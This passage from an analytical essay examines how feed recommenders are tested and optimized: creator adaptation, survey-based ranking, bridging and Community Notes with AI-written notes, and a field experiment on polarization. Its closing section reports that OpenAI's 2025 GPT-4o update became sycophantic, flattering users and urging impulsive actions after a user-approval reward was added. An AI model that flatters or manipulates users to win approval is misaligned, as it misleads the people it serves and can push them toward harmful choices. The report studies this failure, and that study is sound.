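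Chronological feeds would not solve this problem, because they favor whoever posts most often. Viewers also sometimes welcome low-effort content. The models give a reason to examine what payment depends on, since a scheme that pays per view pays as much for a thousand forgettable videos as for one good video with the same total views.

### Why ordinary A/B tests miss creators' responses

Suppose a platform runs a test that gives 1% of users a new ranker, which doubles the reach of angry posts among them. An author's angry posts gain about 1% in total reach, far too little for the author to notice. Authors keep writing as before, so the test measures the new ranker only on posts written under the old one. After a full launch, the reach of angry posts doubles and authors begin to adapt. But as in the experiments on individual feeds, a comparison group kept on the old ranker would also read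 the changed posts, so comparing the groups would not isolate the effect of the adaptation.

Hron and colleagues add that creators often take a while to adapt, so a two-week test may end too soon.

Assigning creators instead of viewers to the two groups causes another problem, because creators compete for the same viewers' time and attention. If viewers spend 100 minutes a day on a platform, split equally between two groups of creators, boosting one group might raise its share to 60 minutes and cut the other's to 40. The test would show a 50% advantage for boosted creators, but boosting everyone would leave each group at 50 minutes. *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (2023) describes this competition at Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and proposes a statistical correction for it.

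### Experiments on creators

A cleaner method divides the platform into separate worlds, in which each group of viewers sees posts only from its own group of creators. A boosted creator then can't take viewers from the comparison group. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) describes an eight-day experiment with about a million videos that used three such worlds. One ran the new algorithm, another ran the old one, and the third ran a simpler creator test. The researchers used the first two to check the results of the third.

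*Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kuaishou system that finds viewers for each new video, in addition to finding videos for each viewer. The system picks 200 likely viewers for every upload. It gives more weight to likes and comments than to watch time, because creators can see likes and comments and tend to post more after receiving them. When Kuaishou tested the system using separate worlds, the number of people posting each day rose gradually and was 2.9% higher after 21 days, so a one-week test would have missed much of the increase.

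LinkedIn tried a similar idea with a less demanding design, which assigns small clusters of connected users to each version. According to *Feedback Shaping* (2021), a ranking rule that took creators' need for feedback into account raised the number of retained creators by 5.26%. The clusters partly overlap, so the true effect may be larger.

Snap's engineers measured how creators respond when they lose some of their audience. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe groups that used the same ranking policy and differed only in how many creators and viewers they contained. Creators whose new posts got 32% less viewing time submitted 2.4% fewer posts, and those who lost 46% submitted 3.6% fewer. Creators do respond to reach, but over two months they cut their posting only slightly. This fits the American news outlets, which kept posting after they had lost most of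 their reactions.

These published results cover how many people post, how much they post and how many viewers they reach, but not what the posts say. If a party went from half negative posts to 80% without posting more often, a count of posts would not show the change. Platforms could also measure tone by using a language model to rate posts, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X.

The experiments are also expensive. A viewer who can see only a tenth of the creators gets worse recommendations, and at Snap viewing time for new posts fell by 12% compared with viewers who could see 70% of creators. Shen and colleagues estimate the loss for a group that contains a fraction p of all creators as

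Loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

where α depends on how rare very good matches are. For viewing time α was about 15, so keeping the loss to 5% takes 47% of all creators and viewers in each group. Two groups of that size use up nearly the whole platform, which leaves room for only one such experiment at a time, alongside the thousands of viewer tests that a big company runs each year.

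## Ranking by what users say they value

Many platforms again ask users what they think of individual posts, as the earliest recommenders did, but they now survey a small random sample and use a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. The answers can correct for clicks that give a misleading picture of what users value. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2018 remark by Zuckerberg that people engage more with posts as the posts get closer to breaking Facebook's rules, even when people say afterwards that they dislike them.

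### From one question to a ranking

In an item survey, the company asks a user about a single post or video, such as whether it was worth their time. It chooses at random which views to ask about, which avoids the problem that most likes and comments come from a small share of users. It then trains a model to predict the answer, gives the prediction a weight in the value function, and runs A/B tests to see whether retention and quality scores rise. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used such surveys.

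Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok adds weighted predictions of survey answers to its usual ranking score. TikTok asks users in one survey whether they liked a recent video, and in another whether the video is suitable for TikTok and, if not, what is wrong with it.

Survey answers are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou that shows a question on about 0.5% of video views. Users answer fewer than 2% of the questions, or less than one per 10,000 views.

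The people who answer surveys aren't typical users. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 enthusiasts, of whom 80% are satisfied, and 1,000 casual users, of whom 40% are, so that 60% are satisfied overall. If 10% of the enthusiasts answer but only 1% of the casual users do, the platform gets 110 answers, 84 of them positive, and concludes that 76% are satisfied. TikTok corrects for this with a second model that predicts how likely each person is to answer. It weights each answer by the inverse of that probability, 10 for an enthusiast and 100 for a casual user, which brings the estimate back to 60%. This works only as far as the second model correctly predicts who will answer.

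One platform at the workshop reported a weak correlation, typically about 0.2, between its predictions and users' answers. If half of all answers are "yes" and the predictions are calibrated, a correlation of 0.2 means the predictions have a standard deviation of only 10 percentage points. Most posts would then get a prediction between 40% and 60%. Calibrated here means that, for example, posts given a 60% chance of a "yes" get one 60% of the time.

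A weak predictor needs a large weight to change the ranking. On engagement alone, the holiday photographs in the first section's example scored 0.95 and the angry news story 2.15. Suppose the model gives the photographs a 60% chance of being worth this user's time and the story 45%. With a weight of 3 on that prediction, the story still ranks higher, 3.50 to 2.75. With a weight of 10, the photographs rank higher, 6.95 to 6.65, but the larger weight also increases the effect of the model's mistakes.

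### What the tests found

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political posts, which cut views of misinformation by 12%. The question didn't mention accuracy, so people's sense of what was worth their time was apparently related to accuracy.

Facebook also asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. A 2020 internal analysis found that posts with very high reach, especially those in the top 1–2%, got fewer "good" answers and more "bad" ones than average. Ranking may not be the only reason, because a post that reaches millions also reaches more people outside its intended audience, who may judge it more harshly.

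In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that item surveys improve retention. Several platforms had said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention but that others did not. Three companies have since published results.

| Company | Question | Change in answers | Change in retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok, 2024 | Is the video suitable for TikTok? | "Inappropriate" down 2.06% | +0.01%, for an improved version of the model |
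| Kuaishou, 2026 | Are you satisfied with this video? | "Satisfied" up 0.5–0.9%, "dissatisfied" down 0.7–1.1% | +0.04% |
| Meta, 2026 | How well does this video match your interests? | High ratings up 5.4%, low ratings down 6.84% | Up, size not published |

The retention figures are small and don't all measure the same thing. TikTok's 0.01% is the gain from making an existing survey model more accurate, so the effect of using surveys at all could be larger. Kuaishou's figure comes from a one-week test.

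Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the largest test, with over 10 million users. Engineers had been using rules of thumb to identify videos that matched a person's interests, but according to survey answers, only 48.3% of the videos these rules picked were a match. A small model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. Videos with high predicted interest now get a modest boost on Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Total engagement rose by 5.2% in the test, which is a very large effect for this industry.

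The better survey answers are the least surprising result, because each company trained its model on the same question it used to judge the outcome. Independent measures are more informative. At TikTok, reports of bad videos fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%, and at Meta, violations of its content rules fell by 0.34%. All three accounts come from the companies' own engineers, and a company has little reason to publish a survey model that failed.

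### What an answer means

Small changes in wording alter the answers. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes *you* angry and asking whether it would make *people* angry. They also found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. Nearly everything people bother to rate will qualify as "worth your time", for instance. YouTube dealt with this in one survey by offering one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

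The posts around a survey question can also affect how people answer it. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to running feed experiments, warns that people who answer a question inside a feed have just read the posts above it and may still see others around it. Some people also tap an answer at random, a problem Yu and colleagues had not solved.

Even when users answer sincerely, they may describe the person they would like to be. In Hendrix's *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024), a podcast interview, the former Meta researcher Ravi Iyer says surveys get closer to what people "want to want". That is an advantage if, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, much clicking is impulsive. But someone may praise a documentary and never finish it. The feeds that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated preferences were less hostile than Twitter's but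 more one-sided.

Companies can also choose a survey question for the answers they expect it to produce. Several platforms had tried different wordings until they found one whose answers correlated with their existing quality scores. According to former employees, Facebook picked "good for the world" because it correlated with other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can use an innocuous question like this to justify a more controversial decision to demote certain posts. A question chosen this way may still be useful, but its agreement with the quality scores is not independent evidence that users share the company's idea of quality.

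### Satisfaction with the whole feed

User-level surveys ask about a person's overall experience or their life in general. Hardly any change in ranking affects the answers, although these surveys seem a better guide than surveys about individual videos, because a person can find each video worthwhile and still feel they wasted the evening.

Facebook's 2018 switch to ranking by meaningful social interactions was about as large as ranking changes get. Compared with a holdout group, it raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. This suggests the new ranking was not the main cause of users' complaints about their feeds that summer, at least among the most contented users. A survey of 100,000 people with a six-month holdout found no difference in general well-being.

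Effects on broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. If people rate their lives from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of a point. By the usual formula for the size of an A/B test, detecting an effect that small requires 16 ÷ 0.05² = 6,400 survey responses per group, and detecting one of 0.01 requires 160,000. At a response rate of 2%, getting 160,000 responses means surveying 8 million people in each group.

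*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for up to six months across Facebook, Reddit and X. It found no effect on well-being, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The experiment could change feeds only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

Platforms can improve users' answers to narrow survey questions more easily than their answers to broad ones. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes on posts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but did not improve general well-being. One platform's summary was that "a narrow scope works", meaning that a company can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers but can't easily make teenagers happier.

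None of this shows that feeds have no effect on well-being. An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations could come from an effect of 0.5 on one user in ten and none on the rest. Someone with an eating disorder may react very differently to diet videos than most people do.

An academic collaboration with Meta set out to optimize directly for answers to this kind of survey. Stray and Hadfield (2023) announced an experiment on Facebook volunteers in their WIRED article *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*. Over three months, the researchers would repeatedly ask participants about good experiences on Facebook, such as spending time with friends or getting useful advice. They would then model how the answers depended on the sources and topics in each person's feed. Finally, they would run the experiment again with a feed chosen to produce the best answers over time.

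The modeling step looks like the hard part, because each answer to a long-term survey reflects everything a person saw in the preceding weeks, along with the rest of that person's life, while an item survey links one answer to one video. The researchers had a contractual right to publish the results and, if the project stopped early, to explain why. No results appear to have been published by December 2026, so steering a feed by long-term surveys remains untested in public.

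### Settings and defaults

Users can also tell a platform what they want without waiting for a survey, through controls such as "see less like this", muted words and a chronological option. But most platforms at the workshop said that no more than a few percent of their users touch any control other than the follow button.

Defaults therefore matter a great deal. A 2021 Meta document, quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, compares two ways of offering hidden like counts. When people had to turn the feature on, 0.72% did so. When it was on by default, 35% left it on. The other 65% must have switched the counts back on, so people do change some settings. They act when a default takes away something they notice, and a feed's ranking is much harder to notice than a missing like count.

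More people use a control when it is easier to reach, and one platform raised participation tenfold this way. Facebook put a small X on each post. Clicking it removes the post and signals that the user disliked it. Negative feedback is still rare, at about 0.5% of the volume of positive reactions. Some people also abuse it by reporting or blocking accounts to reduce an opponent's reach, so platforms cap how much these signals can count.

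### Instructions in plain language

A menu of settings can't list everything that people might want, such as funny posts that aren't mean. Language models let users simply write it down. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add the request to the ordinary ranking score:

New score = ordinary score + w × (fit between the item and the request)

Asking a language model to judge every item for every request would take far too much computation on a platform with billions of posts. The researchers therefore had one judge a sample of films against 220,000 simulated requests, and trained smaller models to imitate its judgments. These match requests with films by comparing lists of numbers, much as X's search component matches users with posts. The system can compute the films' lists in advance, so a new request needs only one call to a model. The method also takes little enough computation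 to use in candidate generation, which matters because later ranking can't recover an item that was left out of the pool.

The weight w decides how much the request counts. Suppose a user asks for thoughtful history videos but usually watches celebrity clips. A celebrity clip has an ordinary score of 0.8 and a fit of 0.1, while a history video has an ordinary score of 0.3 and a fit of 0.9. The history video ranks higher only if w is above 0.625. If the company sets w by A/B test and judges the test by watch time, the outer loop may well settle on a value so low that users get celebrity clips whatever they request. Carroll and colleagues mention that a platform could let users set the weight themselves.

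They tried the method on 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, who spent eight minutes looking for films with ordinary filters and eight minutes with the plain-language box as well.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ease of expressing preferences (1–7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Sense of control (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
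| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "interested" | 14% | 16% |

All the differences are significant except the last, and with 19 people the study could easily have missed a real change in engagement in either direction. The participants were film enthusiasts who had come to choose a film, whereas someone who opens a feed on the bus may have no request in mind. The researchers also set w at 0.995, so the study mostly tested films chosen by request and hardly tested the method's intended balance between requests and past behavior.

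The main doubt about all such systems is whether enough people will use them. Some workshop participants had warned that people who won't tap a button may not write a sentence either. *Bonsai* (2025), a system for building feeds around users' stated intentions, cites research in which people were most willing to give such input when it took little effort and clearly changed the results. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) adds that people differ over what counts as toxic, so a personal description could spare them posts that a platform-wide rule would let through. It also says that designers have not yet settled on the best way to ask users what they want. One Letterboxd user worried instead that a precise request would return exactly what it described, and took to "deliberately underspecifying".

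### Another proxy to over-optimize?

A user's answer only approximates what they value, and the system has to predict that answer. Both steps add errors, and picking the posts with the highest predictions favors those whose errors raised their scores, much as picking the best test results favors lucky ones.

Some of the errors come from engagement itself. Meta's survey model uses the main model's predictions of likes, watch time and similar actions as inputs, so errors in those predictions may carry over to the survey model. Kuaishou checked its survey by confirming that satisfied viewers also watched and interacted more than usual. This is somewhat reassuring, but the survey is useful only because answers and behavior sometimes disagree.

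Companies can also slip back into judging by engagement. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) tests a correction for bias in the data that rankers use as a sign of satisfaction. The test ran for seven days on top of Kuaishou's survey-based system, and the paper reports improvements in all of what it calls user satisfaction metrics. The metrics it lists are retention, time in the app, watch time, views, likes, follows, forwards and comments, none of which come from survey answers.

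Users and creators may also learn to exploit surveys. Bergen and Shaw reported in 2019 that loyal fans give YouTube stars glowing survey responses and that hostile groups coordinate negative ones. Random sampling offers some protection because users can't choose to be surveyed, but low response rates undo much of it. At Kuaishou's rates, 10,000 devoted fans who each watch a video once would see about 50 questions. If they answered all of them, they would supply as many answers as 500,000 ordinary views. TikTok's weighting would reduce their influence if TikTok identified them as eager to respond.

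The best reply to this worry is that a company needn't rely on any one signal. In the first section's example, a post that was 2 points above average on a metric was only 1 point above average in value. If a company averages two such metrics with independent errors, a post that scores 2 points above average on the combination is about 1.33 points above average in value. If both metrics have the same errors, the second one adds nothing. A survey model built from predicted likes is therefore a poor check on likes. Signals from different sources, such as surveys, user reports, paid raters and long holdouts, are better checks on one another.

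In 2022 Facebook tested something close to this by training a model on the X button and similar negative feedback, then using its predictions in ranking. Survey answers improved even though the model had not been trained on them. "Worth your time" rose by 3.3% and "leads to useful political discussions" by 4.3%. Inflammatory viral posts became 8–10% less common. Over-optimization is a less likely explanation when a change improves measures it did not target.

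This kind of check works only while some measures stay out of the ranking formula. A company could rank by one survey question, judge the result by another, and change the second from time to time so that neither engineers nor automated agents can tune for it. It would also have to act when the measures disagree, for instance by holding back a launch that raises predicted satisfaction but also the number of posts people report.

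## Ranking by approval across opposing groups

Ranking by what each user wants to see can leave a feed one-sided, as it did in the experiment by Milli and colleagues. Bridging tries to avoid this by favoring items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Ovadya (2022) proposed in *Bridging-Based Ranking* that platforms use it to reduce division. Its best-known use so far is Community Notes, X's system of user-written fact-checks.

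Suppose 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning users see the same three posts.

| Post | Likes on the left | Likes on the right | Total likes | Likes on the less favorable side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on a right-wing politician | 90 | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| Guide to a new voting law | 45 | 40 | 85 | 40 |
| Puppy video | 42 | 41 | 83 | 41 |

Ranking by total likes puts the attack first. Ranking by the last column, a simple form of bridging, puts it far behind the other two. The puppy video also ranks slightly above the guide, which is a known weakness of the method.

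Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, call approval across opposing groups "diverse approval". They treat it as a rough sign of their goal, more understanding and trust between those groups. Showing people more posts from the other side is a different idea, and they cite research suggesting that it can make relations worse.

Facebook had evidence for such a signal by 2020. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal study of comments, which found that content with engagement from a politically diverse audience "tends to have much higher quality" than content that engages only one side. The signs of quality included more helpful and respectful language and less engagement with bullying. Several other platforms had built similar measures, and participants at the 2024 workshop widely believed that diverse engagement was correlated with quality. But these correlations come from a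 time when authors had little reason to seek approval from both sides, and they may weaken once a platform starts to reward such approval.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

Volunteers on X write short notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and rate each other's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Twitter started the system in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm, which predicts each rating as

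Predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- **μ** is the average across all ratings.
- **iᵤ** is the rater's leniency, or "Contributor Friendliness" in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).
- **iₙ** is the note's own helpfulness.
- **fᵤ** and **fₙ** are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side.

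Every hour, software recalculates the values that best fit all the ratings. It receives no information about who is on the left or the right, but raters who agreed about earlier notes end up close together on the scale. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) calls identifying people with diverse viewpoints the fundamental challenge of bridging, and points out that Community Notes does it using only votes.

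According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X shows a note to everyone if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

To see why support from one side isn't enough, suppose μ and the raters' leniency add up to 0.4, and each rater's viewpoint is either +0.5 or −0.5. Only raters at +0.5 have rated a particular note, and all of them called it helpful. The model has to explain the remaining 0.6 of each rating by the note's helpfulness, iₙ, or its viewpoint, fₙ. The fitting procedure penalizes large values, five times as heavily for iₙ as for fₙ, so it attributes much of the support to viewpoint, and iₙ can reach only about 0.27. If raters at −0.5 also call the note helpful, viewpoint can't explain the agreement, and iₙ approaches 0.6 as ratings accumulate.

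The number of ratings matters because the penalty pulls iₙ toward zero when there are few of them. Laprevotte estimates that a note with k ratings gets

iₙ ≈ r × k ÷ (k + 9)

where r is the average part of its ratings that leniency and viewpoint don't explain. A note with r = 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and a note with r = 0.5 needs 36. The designers accepted that this would hold back some good notes. Wojcik and colleagues write that they cared more about not showing bad ones.

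### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The notes that pass are usually accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines, the topic that researchers have checked most carefully. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X, cites a study that found 97% of the vaccine notes it examined entirely accurate. Experts can often give a clear verdict on vaccines, so the figure may be lower for political disputes.

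Notes also reduce sharing once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note, and another that found a 62% reduction in spread. But Laprevotte reports that notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, and historically about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened by then. If reposts follow the same pattern, a note that prevents 46% of the remaining reposts reduces the total by only about 9%.

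Most proposed notes never appear. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) counted 1.85 million notes on X up to January 2025. X had shown 7.9% of them and classed 4.0% as not helpful, and the other 88.1% were still undecided. Meta, which adopted X's approach in 2025, published 6% of proposed notes. Laprevotte cites a March 2026 opinion in which Meta's Oversight Board gave this figure and concluded that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

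Many notes stay undecided because too few people rate them. Laprevotte rebuilt X's main Community Notes algorithm and examined about 530,000 undecided notes that failed only because their helpfulness score, iₙ, was too low. A third of them would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in this third, 44% got no ratings from eligible raters after the first day.

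X responded in late 2025 by adding a second model that can approve notes with fewer ratings. Laprevotte proposes also publishing a note once the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes X has already published. In a replay of notes from November 2025 to August 2026, adding this rule increased the number published by 39%. Raters X had chosen at random called the extra notes helpful 86% of the time, compared with 91% for the notes X selected itself.

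The looser rule would also make it harder for coordinated accounts to block a note but easier for them to promote one. Selvam and colleagues found that small coordinated groups could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes past the main algorithm's threshold, and X has since added defenses.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let developers submit notes written by AI, which human volunteers rate as they do any other note. A year later the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86%. Miller and colleagues found that in June 2026 one system, X's own Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using only 22% of all ratings. On 42% of the posts that had a published note, no human had proposed one.

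An independent field test was less favorable. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found that 13% of their system's notes reached the public, compared with 18% of human notes, and that the AI notes that did took longer (a median of 7.4 hours compared with 5.9). But only 1.1% of the AI notes were classed as not helpful, compared with 4.1% of the human notes. The AI notes were also at a disadvantage because they were submitted later and collected fewer ratings.

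The Community Writer is built to win approval. One of its two writing models was trained on data about which notes people had found helpful. Each model drafts up to three notes, and another model picks the draft most likely to succeed. Other models reject drafts they predict will fail, and the system deletes a published proposal after as few as three ratings if it looks unlikely to succeed. X also lets more successful AI writers submit more notes. An AI writer may submit 50 notes a day if its helpful notes outnumber its unhelpful ones by 10% of its output, and 500 a day if the margin is 20%.

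The bridging score is therefore now being optimized, and Goodhart's law applies to it as it does to clicks. Software could learn to write notes that sound fair to both sides and cite a respectable source, whether or not the source supports the claim. As a partial safeguard, X compares images in the post with screenshots of the cited pages. But Miller and colleagues judge the AI writer by approval, views, speed and use of ratings, none of which measures accuracy directly. Repeating the vaccine study on AI-written notes would be a better test of accuracy.

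### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Community Notes adds text to posts but does not rank the feed by bridging. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the experiment that found no effect on well-being, changed the feeds themselves during and after the 2024 American presidential election. It randomly assigned 9,386 participants to a control group or one of five ranking methods, which a browser extension applied between September 2024 and February 2025.

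- **Constructive posts.** Google's classifiers scored posts and comments for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the extension moved high-scoring ones up.
- **Constructive posts, less toxicity.** The same method also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content.
- **Challenging stereotypes.** The extension replaced some political posts with ideologically surprising ones, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
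- **Diverse approval.** It replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both an average Republican and an average Democrat to find valuable.
- **Added news.** It inserted posts from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

The table shows the effects compared with the control group. Bold marks results that are significant at the 5% level.

| Method | Polarization (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) | Reported experiences (standard deviations) |
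| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.025 |
| Constructive posts, less toxicity | **−0.042** | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** | −0.016 |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 | **−0.064** |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 | −0.010 |
| Added news | **−0.044** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 | **−0.068** |
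| All five, as published | **−0.027** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** | **−0.038** |

The polarization measure combines how warmly people feel toward each party's voters with how comfortable they are having friends from each party. On a 100-point scale, the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. The researchers compare this drop to two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization. About half of the improvement on the combined measure came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, and some people would not count that as progress.

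Trust in other people rose slightly. News knowledge, empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not detectably change.

### How far the headline claim holds

The researchers conclude that bridging content can improve some social outcomes without necessarily hurting a business that depends on engagement. The experiment provides some evidence that changing a feed can slightly reduce polarization, but much weaker evidence for bridging in particular.

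Only two methods reduced polarization significantly on their own. One demoted toxic posts as well as promoting constructive ones, and the other added news. Demoting toxic posts may explain much of the first method's effect, which would fit the result of Piccardi and colleagues, but the experiment can't separate this from the effect of promoting constructive posts. Diverse approval, the only one of the five methods that ranks by predicted approval across parties, had the smallest estimated effect on polarization and reduced time on X by half a minute a day. This isn't a fair test of bridging by actual votes, because the method relied on a language model's guesses about Republicans and Democrats, which the researchers did not systematically check.

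All five estimates for polarization point in the same direction, which the researchers take as a sign that many kinds of change might work. But all five use the same control group, so an unusual control group could have shifted them all the same way.

The pooled polarization result is also statistically fragile. Its standard error implies a p-value of about 0.02, in a study with ten main outcomes, and the 1.5-degree figure alone is significant only at the 10% level. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the experiment, the estimated effect was about half as large and not significant, though that group was also smaller. The evidence is stronger for the decline in reported experiences, which has a p-value of about 0.002.

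The published time figures for all five methods combined are almost identical to those for the first two combined, even though the other three behaved quite differently. For X, the published figure is +0.32 minutes, but a simple average of the five estimates is +0.13. This may be due to the statistical model, which compares people who enrolled at the same time and are equally far into treatment on the same date. The other three methods started about a month late, so they had few matching control users. The reported gain on X therefore probably reflects the two methods that promoted constructive posts, neither of which measures approval across groups.

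Participants spent only about 5.5 minutes a day on desktop Facebook, 3 on X and 2 on Reddit, so the published changes in time spent, though small in minutes, amount to roughly −7% on Facebook, +11% on X and −11% on Reddit. The extension didn't record time spent on phones, so some of the lost minutes may have moved to phones.

Many participants also missed the last survey, which 3,739 people completed. The treatment and control groups dropped out at similar rates, and people's background characteristics predicted dropout equally well in both. This makes a biased comparison less likely, but the results still mainly describe the people who stayed. The survey took place in January, when participants had spent three to four months with the new rankings rather than six.

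Finally, creators had no reason to respond to feeds that so few people saw. The researchers expect a full launch to reduce polarization more, because journalists and politicians would write for the new ranking. That could happen, but creators could also find ways to get posts classified as constructive when they aren't.

### Objections to bridging

**This ranking favors bland content.** In the first example, the puppy video ranked first. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that diverse approval could fill feeds with cat videos, and suggest combining it with signals that reward more substantial content. A platform can also limit which items are ranked against each other. Community Notes compares only notes, and the diverse-approval method in the field experiment replaced political posts only with other political posts.

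**Ranking this way can bury justified complaints.** Suppose police mistreat a minority that makes up 10% of a town. A post about it wins approval from 90% of that minority but only 20% of everyone else, so a rule that ranks posts by the lower figure puts it below a widely liked puppy post. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge the argument that even destructive conflict may drive social change. They reply that bridging aims to make conflict more constructive, not to remove it or move everyone to the center. They add that engagement ranking rarely gets this much scrutiny before a company launches it.

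Their reply is a fair description of the goal, but under such a rule the majority can still keep a complaint from spreading by disliking it. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), Community Notes raters who called a note helpful may receive negative feedback if the algorithm later classes it as not helpful. People with unusual views then have a reason to guess the verdict instead of giving their own opinion. *Community Notes* (2025) points out that bridging also can't correct bias by omission, such as when nobody writes a note about a false claim.

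People on the left and right can share a prejudice against a third group. To address this, Ovadya and Thorburn propose extra limits on which kinds of agreement a platform rewards, but someone then has to decide on those limits.

**Someone has to define the groups.** X places all viewpoints on a single scale "to avoid overfitting", according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), and expects to add more dimensions as its data grow. If a dispute divides two religions that each have members at both ends of the scale, approval from both ends doesn't show that members of the two religions agree. Ovadya and Thorburn concede that bridging one divide may worsen another. They suggest leaving such decisions to the people affected, through citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public deliberate with facilitators' help. No major platform is known to set its ranking this way.

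Choosing a measure is also partly a moral decision. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced hostility between parties but increased support for political violence. A platform that tracked only hostility would have counted the intervention as a success.

### Redirecting an optimizer that already exists

Ovadya and Thorburn describe a feed as a stack of optimization processes. The stack includes training, ranking and the outer loop, as well as users and creators, who adapt for their own purposes.

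Community Notes shows that changing what a ranking system selects for can be technically simple. Its designers used an existing type of algorithm, one that recommenders use to predict which films a person will like. X removes the part of the prediction that depends on viewpoint and shows everyone the notes that still do well.

Redirecting the people who run the outer loop is harder. If teams judged the field experiment's published results by time spent, a team at Facebook would see a 7% loss and reject the change, while a team at X would see an 11% gain and might launch it. The gain suggests that X's ranker was not already getting as much desktop time as it could, so a less hostile feed need not always cost a company money. Ovadya and Thorburn expect large platforms to adopt bridging only if it is profitable, costs them nothing, or they face strong outside pressure. They also think bridging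 will be hard to maintain while platforms compete for attention.

A new ranking target also gives the people and AI systems that write content something new to optimize. Within ten months of X opening Community Notes to AI writers, one system trained to win approval was producing more than half of the notes the public saw. A platform that ranked its whole feed by bridging should expect creators to adapt in the same way. As with surveys, the platform would need checks that aren't part of the ranking formula, such as having experts verify a random sample of posts that both sides liked.

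## Lessons that carry over to AI assistants

The fifth premise of the precedent argument is that developers choose between versions of AI assistants by measures of use or approval, as feed companies do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does this at least in part. It gives promising new models to a small group of users in an A/B test, then compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Many teams that build AI features would like to skip such tests and rely on quick automated grading. Schultzberg concludes in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, an article for the music service Spotify, that skipping the tests can work only under strong assumptions that are hard to verify.

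### The launch metric can override stated intentions

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. A model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores depend partly on whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

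The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the new signal, combined with other changes in the update, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

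Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the total reward is the main signal plus w times the users' ratings, training favors the flattering answer when w exceeds 0.5. Engineers could pass that point without wanting a flattering model, just by giving more weight to what users like.

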